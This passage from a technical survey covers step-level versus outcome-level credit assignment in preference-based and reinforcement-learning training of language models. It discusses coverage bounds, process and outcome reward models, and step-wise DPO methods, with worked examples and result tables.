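Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using clips of 64 steps. When the policy received positions and other measurements, CPL beat earlier preference methods on five of the six tasks with one comparison per clip. When it received images, CPL performed about as well as P-IQL, which first learns a reward and then a policy, but trained 1.6 times faster with less than a quarter of the parameters. The researchers generated the preferences from estimated regret, so these experiments tested the algorithm and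 not the theory of how people judge.

A smaller test also used real preferences, 100 for each "expert" dataset and 500 for each "replay" dataset. *Preference Transformer* (2023), the other method in the table, uses a weighted sum of step rewards, each of which can depend on everything earlier in the clip. The numbers are performance scores for simulated robots that walk or hop.

| Method | Walker, expert | Walker, replay | Hopper, expert | Hopper, replay |
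|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-IQL (summed reward) | 99.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 60.2 |
| Preference Transformer (weighted sum) | 110.2 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| CPL (regret) | 109.2 | 48.3 | 109.1 | 72.4 |

No model of the rater performs best in every case. Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL did badly on the walker's replay data because a single person labelled the data using rules planned in advance, which may not resemble regret. They also fitted a model that scores whole clips to the few human labels and used it to generate many more labels for CPL, so in this experiment CPL learned about steps from judgements of whole clips.

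### Judgements that no simple sum captures

A rater may decide that one false statement spoils an answer. Suppose a two-sentence answer scores 1 if both sentences are true and 0 otherwise. Correcting a false second sentence adds 1 point if the first is true but nothing if the first is false. Adding up fixed scores for each sentence can't reproduce this judgement, because the correction would add the same amount in both cases.

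A large penalty per error matches the preferences of a rater who considers any answer with an error spoiled, but only approximately and only in some comparisons. If each false sentence lowers the score by 5 points, an error-free answer beats an answer with one error 99.3% of the time. But an answer with one error also beats an answer with two errors 99.3% of the time, even though the rater has no preference between them.

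The difficulty disappears if a sentence's score may depend on the text before it. The first false statement can then lower the total score by 1 point, and later ones can leave it unchanged. The token-level MDP permits this because its state contains all the earlier text. A reward model that scores each sentence in isolation can't do this, and it can't detect a contradiction between two sentences that are each reasonable on their own.

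Similar concerns led researchers in robotics and control to drop the assumption that people judge each step separately. *Preference Transformer* gives critical events more weight than routine ones. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), Early, Bewley and colleagues treat a trajectory as a collection of steps with one known label and learn rewards that depend on earlier steps. On a range of simulated tasks, their models reconstructed such rewards accurately enough to train good policies.

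Even the choice between a sum and an average is an assumption about the rater. An answer with ten sentences worth 0.5 each has a higher total than one with five sentences worth 0.8 each, 5 to 4, but a lower average. The segment-level method of Yin and colleagues has this mismatch, as noted earlier.

More flexible step rewards can fit more kinds of judgement, but the same labels then determine each step's reward less precisely. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adds up step rewards and acknowledges that comparisons don't determine them uniquely. It therefore has raters record the reasons for each choice, and trains the reward model to predict those reasons as well as the preference.

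### What a whole-answer score gains and gives up

A single score for each finished answer can represent a total, a regret or a rule that one error spoils the whole answer, so the developer doesn't need to know which of these the rater used. Because the score doesn't depend on a theory of how steps combine, a wrong theory can't distort it. The Bradley-Terry model still has to describe the rater's choices reasonably well.

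A score for the whole trajectory gives no principled way to rank two unfinished drafts, find the sentence that made an answer worse or decide whether to abandon a run halfway through. It also can't use a correct theory of the steps, which would let one comparison teach the learner about many other answers that share some of those steps.

Treating each reply in a conversation as one action leaves the rater to account for later turns. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems learned scores for single replies and then ignored later turns, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. This is justified if raters judge by regret, because a reply's score then already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation. If they judge only how much a reply helps immediately, training will favour a quick guess about a slow program over a question that would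 have led to a solution.

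## How much more data does one label per trajectory require?

If a trajectory's score is the sum of its step rewards and different trajectories pass through the same states, one label per trajectory requires only about $H$ times as much data as a label for every step, where $H$ is the number of steps. If a trajectory succeeds only when every step succeeds, the data required can grow exponentially with $H$. In text, no two histories lead to the same state, so the theorem behind the first result guarantees little. All these results count labelled trajectories, and the noise that long trajectories add to each gradient is a separate problem.

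### Two measures of coverage

Suppose a learner has a fixed set of trajectories from one policy, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, and wants to know how well another policy, $\pi$, would do. Let $d^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that $\pi$ produces the trajectory $\tau$, and $d^\pi(s,a)$ the probability that it reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Coverage is how well the data include what $\pi$ will do, and theorists measure it in two ways:

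$$C_{\text{traj}} = \max_\tau \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(\tau)}, \qquad C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)}.$$

A large ratio means that the new policy often does something that the data rarely contain.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and two actions per step. The data come from choosing actions uniformly at random, and the new policy always takes one particular action at each step. Random choices produce the new policy's trajectory with probability $2^{-20}$, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. Now suppose the state is only the step number, so all histories lead to the same state after each step. In each state, the new policy takes its action with probability 1 and the data contain that action half the time, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2.

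Merging histories also lets the learner learn about many trajectories from one label. Suppose the score is a sum over 20 steps and the labels are exact. The unknowns are the difference in reward between the two actions at each step, plus one overall constant, so the labels of 21 suitably varied trajectories determine the scores of all 1,048,576. If every history is instead a separate state with its own reward, each trajectory can have any score, and a label on one gives no information about the others.

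### Why errors on single steps can't stay hidden

A learner that sees only total scores can still estimate a reward for each step by choosing step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. It can then use these estimates as step labels and run any algorithm designed for such labels. But errors in the estimates for different steps may cancel in the data and not under the new policy.

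Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this danger is limited. They scale total scores to lie between 0 and 1. With $n$ labelled trajectories, the error in the new policy's estimated score is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of order

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. The simpler argument gives a bound with $C_{\text{traj}}$ in place of $H^3 C_{\text{sa}}$. In the 20-step example, and ignoring constants, this replaces a factor of 1,048,576 with 16,000. With 10 steps it would replace 1,024 with 2,000, so the new bound helps only when trajectories are long enough.

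The key step is the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. Let $f(s,a)$ be the error in the fitted reward for one step and $f(\tau)$ its sum over a trajectory. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \lesssim H^3 C_{\text{sa}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{off}}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

A two-step example shows why reward errors that cancel within a trajectory do little harm. Each step has one state and two actions, A and B, and the fitted rewards reproduce the totals of all four trajectories. AA and BA share their second action and both have zero total error, so the errors for A and B at the first step must be equal, and the same holds at the second step. The fitted rewards can still be wrong by +0.3 at the first step and −0.3 at the second, but only if each error is the same for both actions, so the errors cancel under every policy.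 They are an instance of potential-based shaping, which never changes the best policy.

The general proof relies on the Markov property. Once the state $s_h$ is known, what happened before it is independent of what comes after it, so the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(\tau) \mid s_h\big) = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(\tau_{<h}) \mid s_h\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(\tau_{\ge h}) \mid s_h\big).$$

If total errors are small in the data, then at every state the data visit often, the error accumulated so far and the error still to come must each be nearly constant across trajectories. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often. On trajectories that avoid those states, the accumulated error depends almost entirely on the current state and ends near zero. The proof accounts for the change of policy at each step separately, so it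 does not multiply 20 ratios of 2.

### Why text is different

In the token-level MDP, the state contains all the text so far, so different histories never lead to the same state. If the state in the 20-step example records every earlier choice, the new policy reaches its final state and action with probability 1, while the data reach them with probability $2^{-20}$. The state-action ratio is then also 1,048,576. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures essentially coincide for text, because the last state contains the whole trajectory. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) make the same point about a related measure in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. The theorem is more useful in robotics, where many paths lead to the same position.

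The theorem still holds for text, but it compares two weak guarantees. The standard guarantees for step labels also depend on $C_{\text{sa}}$, so the same factor of a million would apply to them. The result is therefore poor evidence that labels on finished answers are enough for language models, and it doesn't show that step labels would be enough either.

Generalisation may weaken this conclusion. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proposes merging token sequences that have the same meaning, such as "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5". This is valid if the probabilities of the next meaning depend only on the current meaning, not its wording. For example, when a model adds up 20 numbers, only the running total should matter after the tenth. A network may learn to treat texts with the same meaning alike, but the coverage theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

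Restricting the set of policies can also limit the coverage ratio. Xie and colleagues use coverability, the coverage ratio under the best possible dataset for a given set of policies. With 100 candidate policies, a dataset drawn equally from all of them has a ratio of at most 100, however long the answers are. But a developer's data usually come from a reference policy, which may give a much higher ratio.

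The KL penalty also limits the ratio. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of an answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. If the scores $r(x,y)$ lie between 0 and 1, $Z(x)$ is at least 1, so no answer becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely. For an answer of any length, this limit is about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, but it rises to 485 million when $\beta = 0.05$, so it is too loose to help much when the penalty is weak.

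Xie and colleagues show that poor coverage can also make a learner fail when it collects new labels. Their example has one step and two actions, and the reference policy rarely takes the better one. Online DPO, which repeatedly collects labels on its own answers and trains on them, can fail for $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, or about 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$. Credit assignment doesn't cause this failure, because each trajectory is a single action.

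### The price when rewards add up

Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that learning from one label per trajectory takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories when state-action coverage is good. Here $H$ is the number of steps, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the learned policy's expected total reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Some problems require that many trajectories, and Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, needs no more, apart from logarithmic factors. For step labels, earlier work proved a minimum of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 steps and a permitted shortfall of 5 points, these rates give 4 million trajectories for trajectory labels and 40,000 for step labels, ignoring constants. The exponents aren't directly comparable with the $H^3$ of Jia and colleagues, who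 scale the total score to at most 1.

OPAC fits step rewards and values together and evaluates each policy pessimistically, favouring low estimates among those that fit the data. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy. The simpler method of filling in step labels needs data that cover every policy the learner might choose.

Ren and Xie's hard case is a chain like the 20-step example, with one state per step and two actions. The environment contains nothing to explore or predict, so the difficulty must come from the labels. These can be noisy, even randomly 0 or $H$, as long as they stay between 0 and $H$ and are correct on average.

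To compare two actions at one step, the learner averages the labels of the trajectories that contain each. With $n$ labeled trajectories and noise of size $H$, the difference between these averages has an error of about $H/\sqrt{n}$. The learner can't distinguish actions that differ by less than this, so it may lose that much at each of $H$ steps, or $H^2/\sqrt{n}$ in total. Setting this total equal to $\varepsilon$ gives a rough estimate of $n = H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

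Noise therefore accounts for much of the data needed, since 21 trajectories were enough for 20 steps when the labels were exact. The same calculation for step labels gives $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ on this chain, so trajectory labels need $H^2$ times as much data here. Ren and Xie's factor is only $H$ because they compare the hardest problems for each kind of label, and step labels have harder problems than this one.

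Learning from comparisons between trajectories leads to the same dependence on $H$ and coverage, multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model and can be large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a trajectory that leads by 10 points wins 99.995% of comparisons and one that leads by 12 wins 99.999%, so a learner needs many comparisons to tell the two leads apart. The preference bound of Jia and colleagues contains the factor $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible score, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of this factor. The factor is about 7 for $V = 1$ and about 22,000 for $V = 5$.

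### When every step must succeed

Some tasks have no partial success. For example, a proof fails if any step is invalid, so its score behaves like the product of the step scores, each 0 or 1. For this objective, Ren and Xie prove that any learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even if transitions are deterministic and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at most 2. For 20 steps, their bound requires at least 262,144 trajectories to bring the expected shortfall below 1/8.

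For example, suppose a combination lock has 20 two-position dials and the only label is whether it opens. A random setting has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of opening it, and an attempt with 19 correct dials gets the same label as an attempt with none. If the label were the number of correct dials, 21 well-chosen attempts would be enough to find the combination. With a separate label for each dial, one attempt would be enough, because any dial marked wrong must belong in its other position.

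Rewriting this rule as a sum, by letting the state record earlier errors, doesn't avoid the need for more data. The best policy always reaches the last dial without an error, whereas random attempts do so with probability $2^{-19}$. Recording errors in the state therefore raises the state-action ratio from 2 to $2^{20}$.

Ren and Xie measure how much a scoring rule hides differences in step rewards. For two sets of step rewards, they divide the squared differences between the rewards by the squared difference between the resulting scores, each averaged over the data. Their reward process coefficient is the largest such ratio. Two locks whose combinations differ at every dial give different rewards at every step, but their labels differ for only two of the 1,048,576 settings. The coefficient for 20 dials is therefore more than 10 million. The required data grow only polynomially with $H$ for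 scoring rules where this coefficient and a related one for planning are both moderate.

Adding up step labels creates a different problem for such tasks, because it makes mostly correct work look nearly perfect. Emadi points out that a policy with 99% accuracy per step averages 99 correct steps out of 100, but completes all 100 correctly only 37% of the time if errors are independent. Training on the product directly is hard at first, because its gradient contains the factor $p^{H-1}$, where $p$ is the accuracy per step and $H$ is the number of steps. At 95% accuracy and 100 steps, this factor is 0.006. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards the product as accuracy improves.

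### Learning while collecting data

An online learner chooses which trajectories to try next. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an online algorithm that needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}} H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ is coverability for states and actions and the total score is at most 1. The rate also depends on the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions. It is within about a factor of $H$ of the rate for a comparable algorithm that receives step labels.

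The algorithm chooses the reward and value functions together, because fitting the reward first can trap the learner. In the researchers' example, there are two steps and the actions matter only at the second:

| Candidate reward | First step | Second step, action A | Second step, action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both candidate rewards give B a total of 0.39, but A totals 0.40 under the true reward and 0.38 under the false one. If the learner settles on the false reward, B looks best, so it never tries A, which is the only way to discover the mistake. It therefore stays 0.01 below the best score however many trajectories it collects.

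Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem where the difference between the two kinds of label is exponential. The learner looks for a hidden direction $v$ in $d$ dimensions by choosing a direction $a$ from a large set. The rewards of the two steps are

$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\max(0, \langle a, v\rangle - b) + \langle a, v\rangle + 1\big), \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(1 - \langle a, v\rangle\big),$$

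where $\langle a, v \rangle$ measures how closely the directions agree. The second reward shows the learner whether it is getting closer, so with step labels it needs only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. The total, however, is

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\max(0, \langle a, v\rangle - b).$$

The informative terms cancel. The threshold $b$ is high enough that every direction except $v$ scores exactly 2/3, so the learner has to try the directions one by one. In 100 dimensions, the construction allows about 640 million directions.

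This is consistent with the algorithm's guarantee, because each direction leads to a different state and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is as large as the number of directions. Step labels make the problem easy because the individual rewards have a simple form, which is hidden when they are summed. The example is artificial, but it rules out a theorem that outcome labels are always nearly as good as step labels. It also shows that the number of steps alone doesn't determine how much more data outcome labels require, because this problem has only two steps.

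### How far back a final result is informative

Emadi asks how many final results it takes to tell whether an early step was good. Later steps can blur the difference, for example by repairing a mistake or by spoiling good work. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how distinguishable the two cases are immediately after step $t$, and let $\eta$ be the largest fraction of this difference that survives each later step. At most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ remains at the end, so a reliable test based on final results needs at least about

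$$n \approx \frac{1}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

trajectories. Solving for the distance gives the critical horizon, $\ln(n\Delta^2)/\ln(1/\eta)$, beyond which $n$ results are too few.

Suppose a line of reasoning is either on track or off track, and each step switches it between the two with probability $p$. Then $\eta = (1-2p)^2$, which is about 0.9 for $p = 2.6\%$. With a million results and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the critical horizon is about 109 steps. If $p$ is 8.2%, $\eta$ is about 0.7 and the horizon falls to 32 steps, with only two more gained by doubling the data.

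Occasional checks can replace per-step labels because each step only has to influence the next check. With a horizon of 32 steps, three evenly spaced checks divide a 100-step process into four stretches of 25, each shorter than the horizon. Emadi proves that even spacing gives the best worst-case result when every step blurs the signal equally.

The bound applies to tests that use only final results. A learner that can recognise "on track" and "off track" in different trajectories could estimate how each step leads to the next and combine these estimates, as a bootstrapping critic does. In the two-state example, it would only need to learn that a trajectory that is on track now is more likely to be on track at the next step. Emadi also interprets the flat predictions of critics in language-model training as the best possible response to a faded signal. The jumps in success rate that Li and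 colleagues measured are evidence that this doesn't fully explain the flat predictions.

A faded signal also means that the step has little effect on success under the current policy. Misjudging it may therefore do little harm, but the step can become decisive as the policy improves. In the combination lock, when the other 19 dials are set at random, getting the first dial right raises the chance of opening the lock from zero to $2^{-19}$. Once the other 19 are right, whether the lock opens depends entirely on the first dial.

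### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

Developers can produce step labels from outcomes by having a model finish partial solutions many times, as Li and colleagues did to check critics. The success rate after a step estimates its Q-value ($Q^\pi$ in the definition of advantage), and subtracting the success rate before the step gives the advantage. Q-values and advantages rank the possible next steps in the same order, but training on the sum of Q-values over a trajectory can produce a different policy than training on the sum of advantages.

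Jia and colleagues prove that advantages are safe. Let $\mu$ be the policy that finishes the partial solutions, $J(\pi)$ the expected score of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{A^\mu}(\pi)$ its expected total when the step rewards are the advantages of $\mu$. Then

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the same policy is best under both rewards, even if $\mu$ is a poor policy. With deterministic transitions, this follows because the values cancel, as shown earlier.

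Q-values lack this property. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, the first action leads to state b or state c and earns nothing. The second action earns 1 or 0 at b, and 2/3 or 1/2 at c. The policy $\mu$ goes to b and would take the worse action in either state. The table shows the totals for a policy that takes the better second action.

| First move | True score | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
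|---|---|---|---|
| To b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| To c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Training on Q-values would choose c and lose 1/3 of a point. The cause is a term that advantages remove:

$$\sum_t Q^\mu(s_t, a_t) = \sum_t A^\mu(s_t, a_t) + \sum_t V^\mu(s_t).$$

Summing Q-values has the same problem as using a state's value as a reward. Suppose a partial solution has a 90% chance of success and the model adds a redundant step that leaves this chance unchanged. The step adds 0.9 to the sum of Q-values but nothing to the sum of advantages, so training a policy on summed Q-values rewards padding.

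Estimating advantages in this way saves human labels but takes more computation. With 100 completions per step, the standard error of each success rate is at most 5 percentage points, and a 20-step solution needs about 2,000 completions. The choice of $\mu$ also matters in practice, because nearly all the estimates will be zero if $\mu$ almost never succeeds, even though exact advantages would still lead to the right policy.

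### What the bounds leave open for pretrained models

A worst-case lower bound shows that there is some problem no learner can solve with too little data, but a particular task may not be such a problem for a model whose pretraining covered much of it. If a pretrained model gets each of 20 independent steps right with probability 95%, it completes the whole task 36% of the time, so labels on its finished attempts are informative. At 80% it succeeds about once in 87 attempts, and at 50% about once in a million. These theorems take the starting policy as given, so we can't use them to predict how often a model will succeed at a particular task.

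The upper bounds are no better as forecasts. They contain the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions or policies. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, counting every possible setting gives a logarithm of about 11 billion, so Jia and colleagues' bound would require more than 11 billion trajectories even before the factors for length and coverage. According to Xie and colleagues, RLHF uses tens of millions of tokens of preference data in total. Networks evidently generalise much better than this count suggests, but the theorems don't show why, or when they will stop doing so. The theorems also assume that the candidates include the true reward or the best policy, which nobody can verify for human preferences. To find out whether a reward model remains accurate as the policy changes, a developer has to collect fresh labels on the new policy's answers.

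## Do step-level labels improve training on reasoning?

Step labels clearly help a model pick the best of several finished solutions. In training, crediting parts of a solution separately has brought faster learning and mostly small gains in accuracy, but training on final answers alone has also worked very well. Step labels are harder to replace when the reasoning has to be right, because checking the final answer doesn't catch faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

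### Two problems with scoring only the answer

Suppose pens cost 3 dollars each, and a customer pays for four pens and a 5-dollar notebook with a 20-dollar bill. A model writes three solutions for the change due:

| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 3 = 13 |
| Line 2 | 12 + 5 = 17 | 12 + 5 = 18 | 13 + 5 = 17 |
| Line 3 | 20 − 17 = 3 | 20 − 18 = 2 | 20 − 17 = 3 |
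| Outcome label | Right | Wrong | Right |

In the bandit framing, the whole of solution B scores 0 because of one bad line, so training also makes its correct first line less likely. C scores 1 despite its two false lines, so training makes those lines more likely.

More data solves the problem with B but not the problem with C. B's first line also appears in A, and over many samples the good and bad updates average out to the right direction. C's false lines lead to the rewarded answer, so maximising final-answer accuracy does not favour A over C. Better credit assignment can reduce the noise from B, but a developer has to change the objective to make training favour A over C.

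### Similar answers, different reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. The outcome-based method had the model write 96 solutions per problem, kept those with the right answer, and trained the model on them over several rounds. Its simplest process-based method trained the model to imitate human-written solutions.

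They also trained two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts after each step whether the final answer will be correct, and is trained only on whether final answers are correct. A process reward model (PRM) predicts whether the steps so far are correct, and is trained on human labels for each step. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions for each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The reasoning error in the table is the percentage of solutions with a correct final answer that contained at least one wrong step.

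| Training | Chosen by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human solutions, then training with ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then training with PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

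The first two rows have nearly the same final-answer error, although a final answer is 1 to 4 tokens long and a written solution takes hundreds. The reasoning error is much higher with final answers only. In one such solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer. The reasoning errors are rough estimates from 200 problems per model. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if only one did.

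Only the last two rows test step labels in policy training, and there the PRM had no advantage. When the trained models wrote a single solution per problem, the final-answer error was 31.2% with the ORM and 34.4% with the PRM. But the comparison was uneven, because the PRM had human labels for only 1,560 solutions, while the ORM learned from 96 solutions for each of about 7,000 problems.

The ORM's predictions also agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

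### Selecting solutions and training a policy

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used far more step labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Its PRM, built on GPT-4, scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, the PRM picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. On more than 200 questions from newer exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote.

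The two large reward models had different training data, so the researchers ran a smaller, matched experiment. They trained smaller reward models on the same set of solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. Some models learned from the PRM's label for each step, some from its label for the whole solution, and some from a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. The PRM's whole-solution labels, which count a solution like C as wrong, came second. So part of the benefit came from detecting bad reasoning behind right answers, and the rest from showing where the errors were.

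Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to scale. In their data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, but step labels did better as their number grew.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" deliberately does not use its step labels to train the model that writes the solutions. Its results are therefore about selecting among finished solutions, although people often cite them as evidence about training. Selection needs only one score per solution, so it fits the bandit framing, and the step labels are used to train a better judge.

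Training a policy demands more of a reward model than choosing the best of $N$ solutions does, because the reward model has to stay accurate as the policy changes. Choosing the best of $N$ can't make any solution more than $N$ times as likely, so with 256 candidates the reward model mostly scores the kinds of solution in its training data. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, and it can make kinds of solution that were almost absent from that data common.

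### Credit from finishing partial solutions

Human step labels are expensive, and they measure correctness instead of advantage, so a true but useless line can get the same mark as the key idea of a proof. The alternative is to estimate a step's effect from repeated completions, called rollouts, as described earlier.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) used rollouts to label steps for a process reward model (PRM). A separate model finished each partial solution eight times. A step's "soft" label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any of them does. With four completions, hard labels agreed with human judgement on 86% of 160 steps, but agreement fell with more completions because a wrong step had more chances to be labelled 1. If the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the step gets a label of 1 with probability $1 - 0.9^4$,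 or 34%, after four completions and 57% after eight.

The resulting PRM scored 44.5% on MATH problems when choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. Wang and colleagues also used both reward models to train 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each policy wrote one solution per problem.

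| Policy and test | Before PPO | PPO with ORM | PPO with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step rewards added between 0.8 and 2.4 points. They took much more computation, because labelling about 440,000 solutions required eight completions per step. The outcome reward came from a learned model, even though a program could have checked the answers exactly, so the experiment doesn't show that step rewards beat a reliable check.

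*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses rollouts without training a PRM. During PPO, the current policy finishes each partial solution nine times, and the average result replaces the critic's prediction. This changes only how credit is assigned to steps, since the final reward still depends on whether the answer is right.

For solution B, suppose the policy succeeds 80% of the time from the prompt and 90% after the correct first line. Suppose also that after "12 + 5 = 18" it succeeds only if it corrects the error, which happens 10% of the time. Each line's advantage is the change in success rate, so the three lines get +0.1, −0.8 and −0.1, which correctly puts most of the blame on line 2.

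Rollouts deal with the noise from solution B, but not with the problem in solution C. C's first line, which is false, might cut the success rate from 80% to 5%. The second false line, "13 + 5 = 17", then raises it to 100% and gets an advantage of +0.95. This correctly credits the line for leading to the right answer, but a teacher would mark both lines wrong.

A partial solution is only text, so restarting from it only requires feeding it back to the model. A success rate estimated from nine rollouts can have a standard error of up to 17 percentage points, but the gradient is unbiased even with one rollout. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO's and the critic's value estimates with the average of 256 rollouts. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of this average 70% to 90% of the time. The critic's were that close much less often at first, and reached 65%. For most of training, the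 critic did little better than chance at identifying the best of five possible next steps. They also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success.

### How a shared prefix creates a new one-action problem

DPO can use step credit without estimating any values. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) does this by comparing two versions of a single step that follow the same correct beginning. In the example, the beginning is the problem plus "4 × 3 = 12", the preferred step is "12 + 5 = 17" and the rejected step is "12 + 5 = 18". If DPO compares two complete solutions instead, they may differ on every line, and training also lowers the probability of the correct lines in the rejected solution.

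Let $h$ be the problem and the shared lines, and let $z^w$ and $z^l$ be the two steps. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^w \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^w \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^l \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^l \mid h)} \right).$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss with $h$ as the prompt and the step as the whole answer. The partition function depends on $h$, which both steps share, so it cancels as before. Step-DPO therefore uses the same bandit framing with a much shorter action.

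The steps do not end the solution, however, so the value of what follows them stays in the comparison. If the only reward comes at the end, adding up the token identity from the derivation of DPO over one unfinished step gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid h)} = V^*(h, z) - V^*(h).$$

The last term is the same for both steps, so the loss is valid if the label reflects which step leaves the better prospects, as measured by $V^*(h, z^w)$ and $V^*(h, z^l)$. A label that marks the first error usually meets this condition, because an error normally ruins the rest of the solution. But a rater who checks only whether each line is true has no basis for preferring a helpful line to a pointless one when both are true.

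To build each pair, Lai and colleagues take a solution with a wrong final answer, have a person or GPT-4 find the first wrong step, and then let the model continue from the preceding steps until it produces a correct alternative. Preferred steps written by the model worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4. With about 10,000 pairs and fewer than 500 training steps, accuracy on MATH rose by nearly 3 points for models with over 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct reached 70.8%.

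*Step-DPO* reports that ordinary DPO brought only marginal improvements in mathematics. But Step-DPO also had extra information, because people or GPT-4 had to locate each error. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) criticises this reliance and objects that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one. It instead trains a PRM without human labels and uses the PRM's scores for all the steps.

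*Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) makes the model's sampling more random after a chosen step, so mistakes are likely to appear after it and there is no need to search for them. In a few examples, the trained model's token rewards identified a wrong expression that ordinary DPO missed. Other methods covered in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) find step pairs by tree search or by using a stronger model as a judge. *Step-KTO* (2025) combines labels for steps and final answers, and reports 59.4% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 56.8% for Step-DPO.

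### The success of final answers alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that a model could improve greatly at mathematical reasoning without step labels. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained with GRPO, which gives every token of a response the same credit, without first being trained on worked solutions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed a required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

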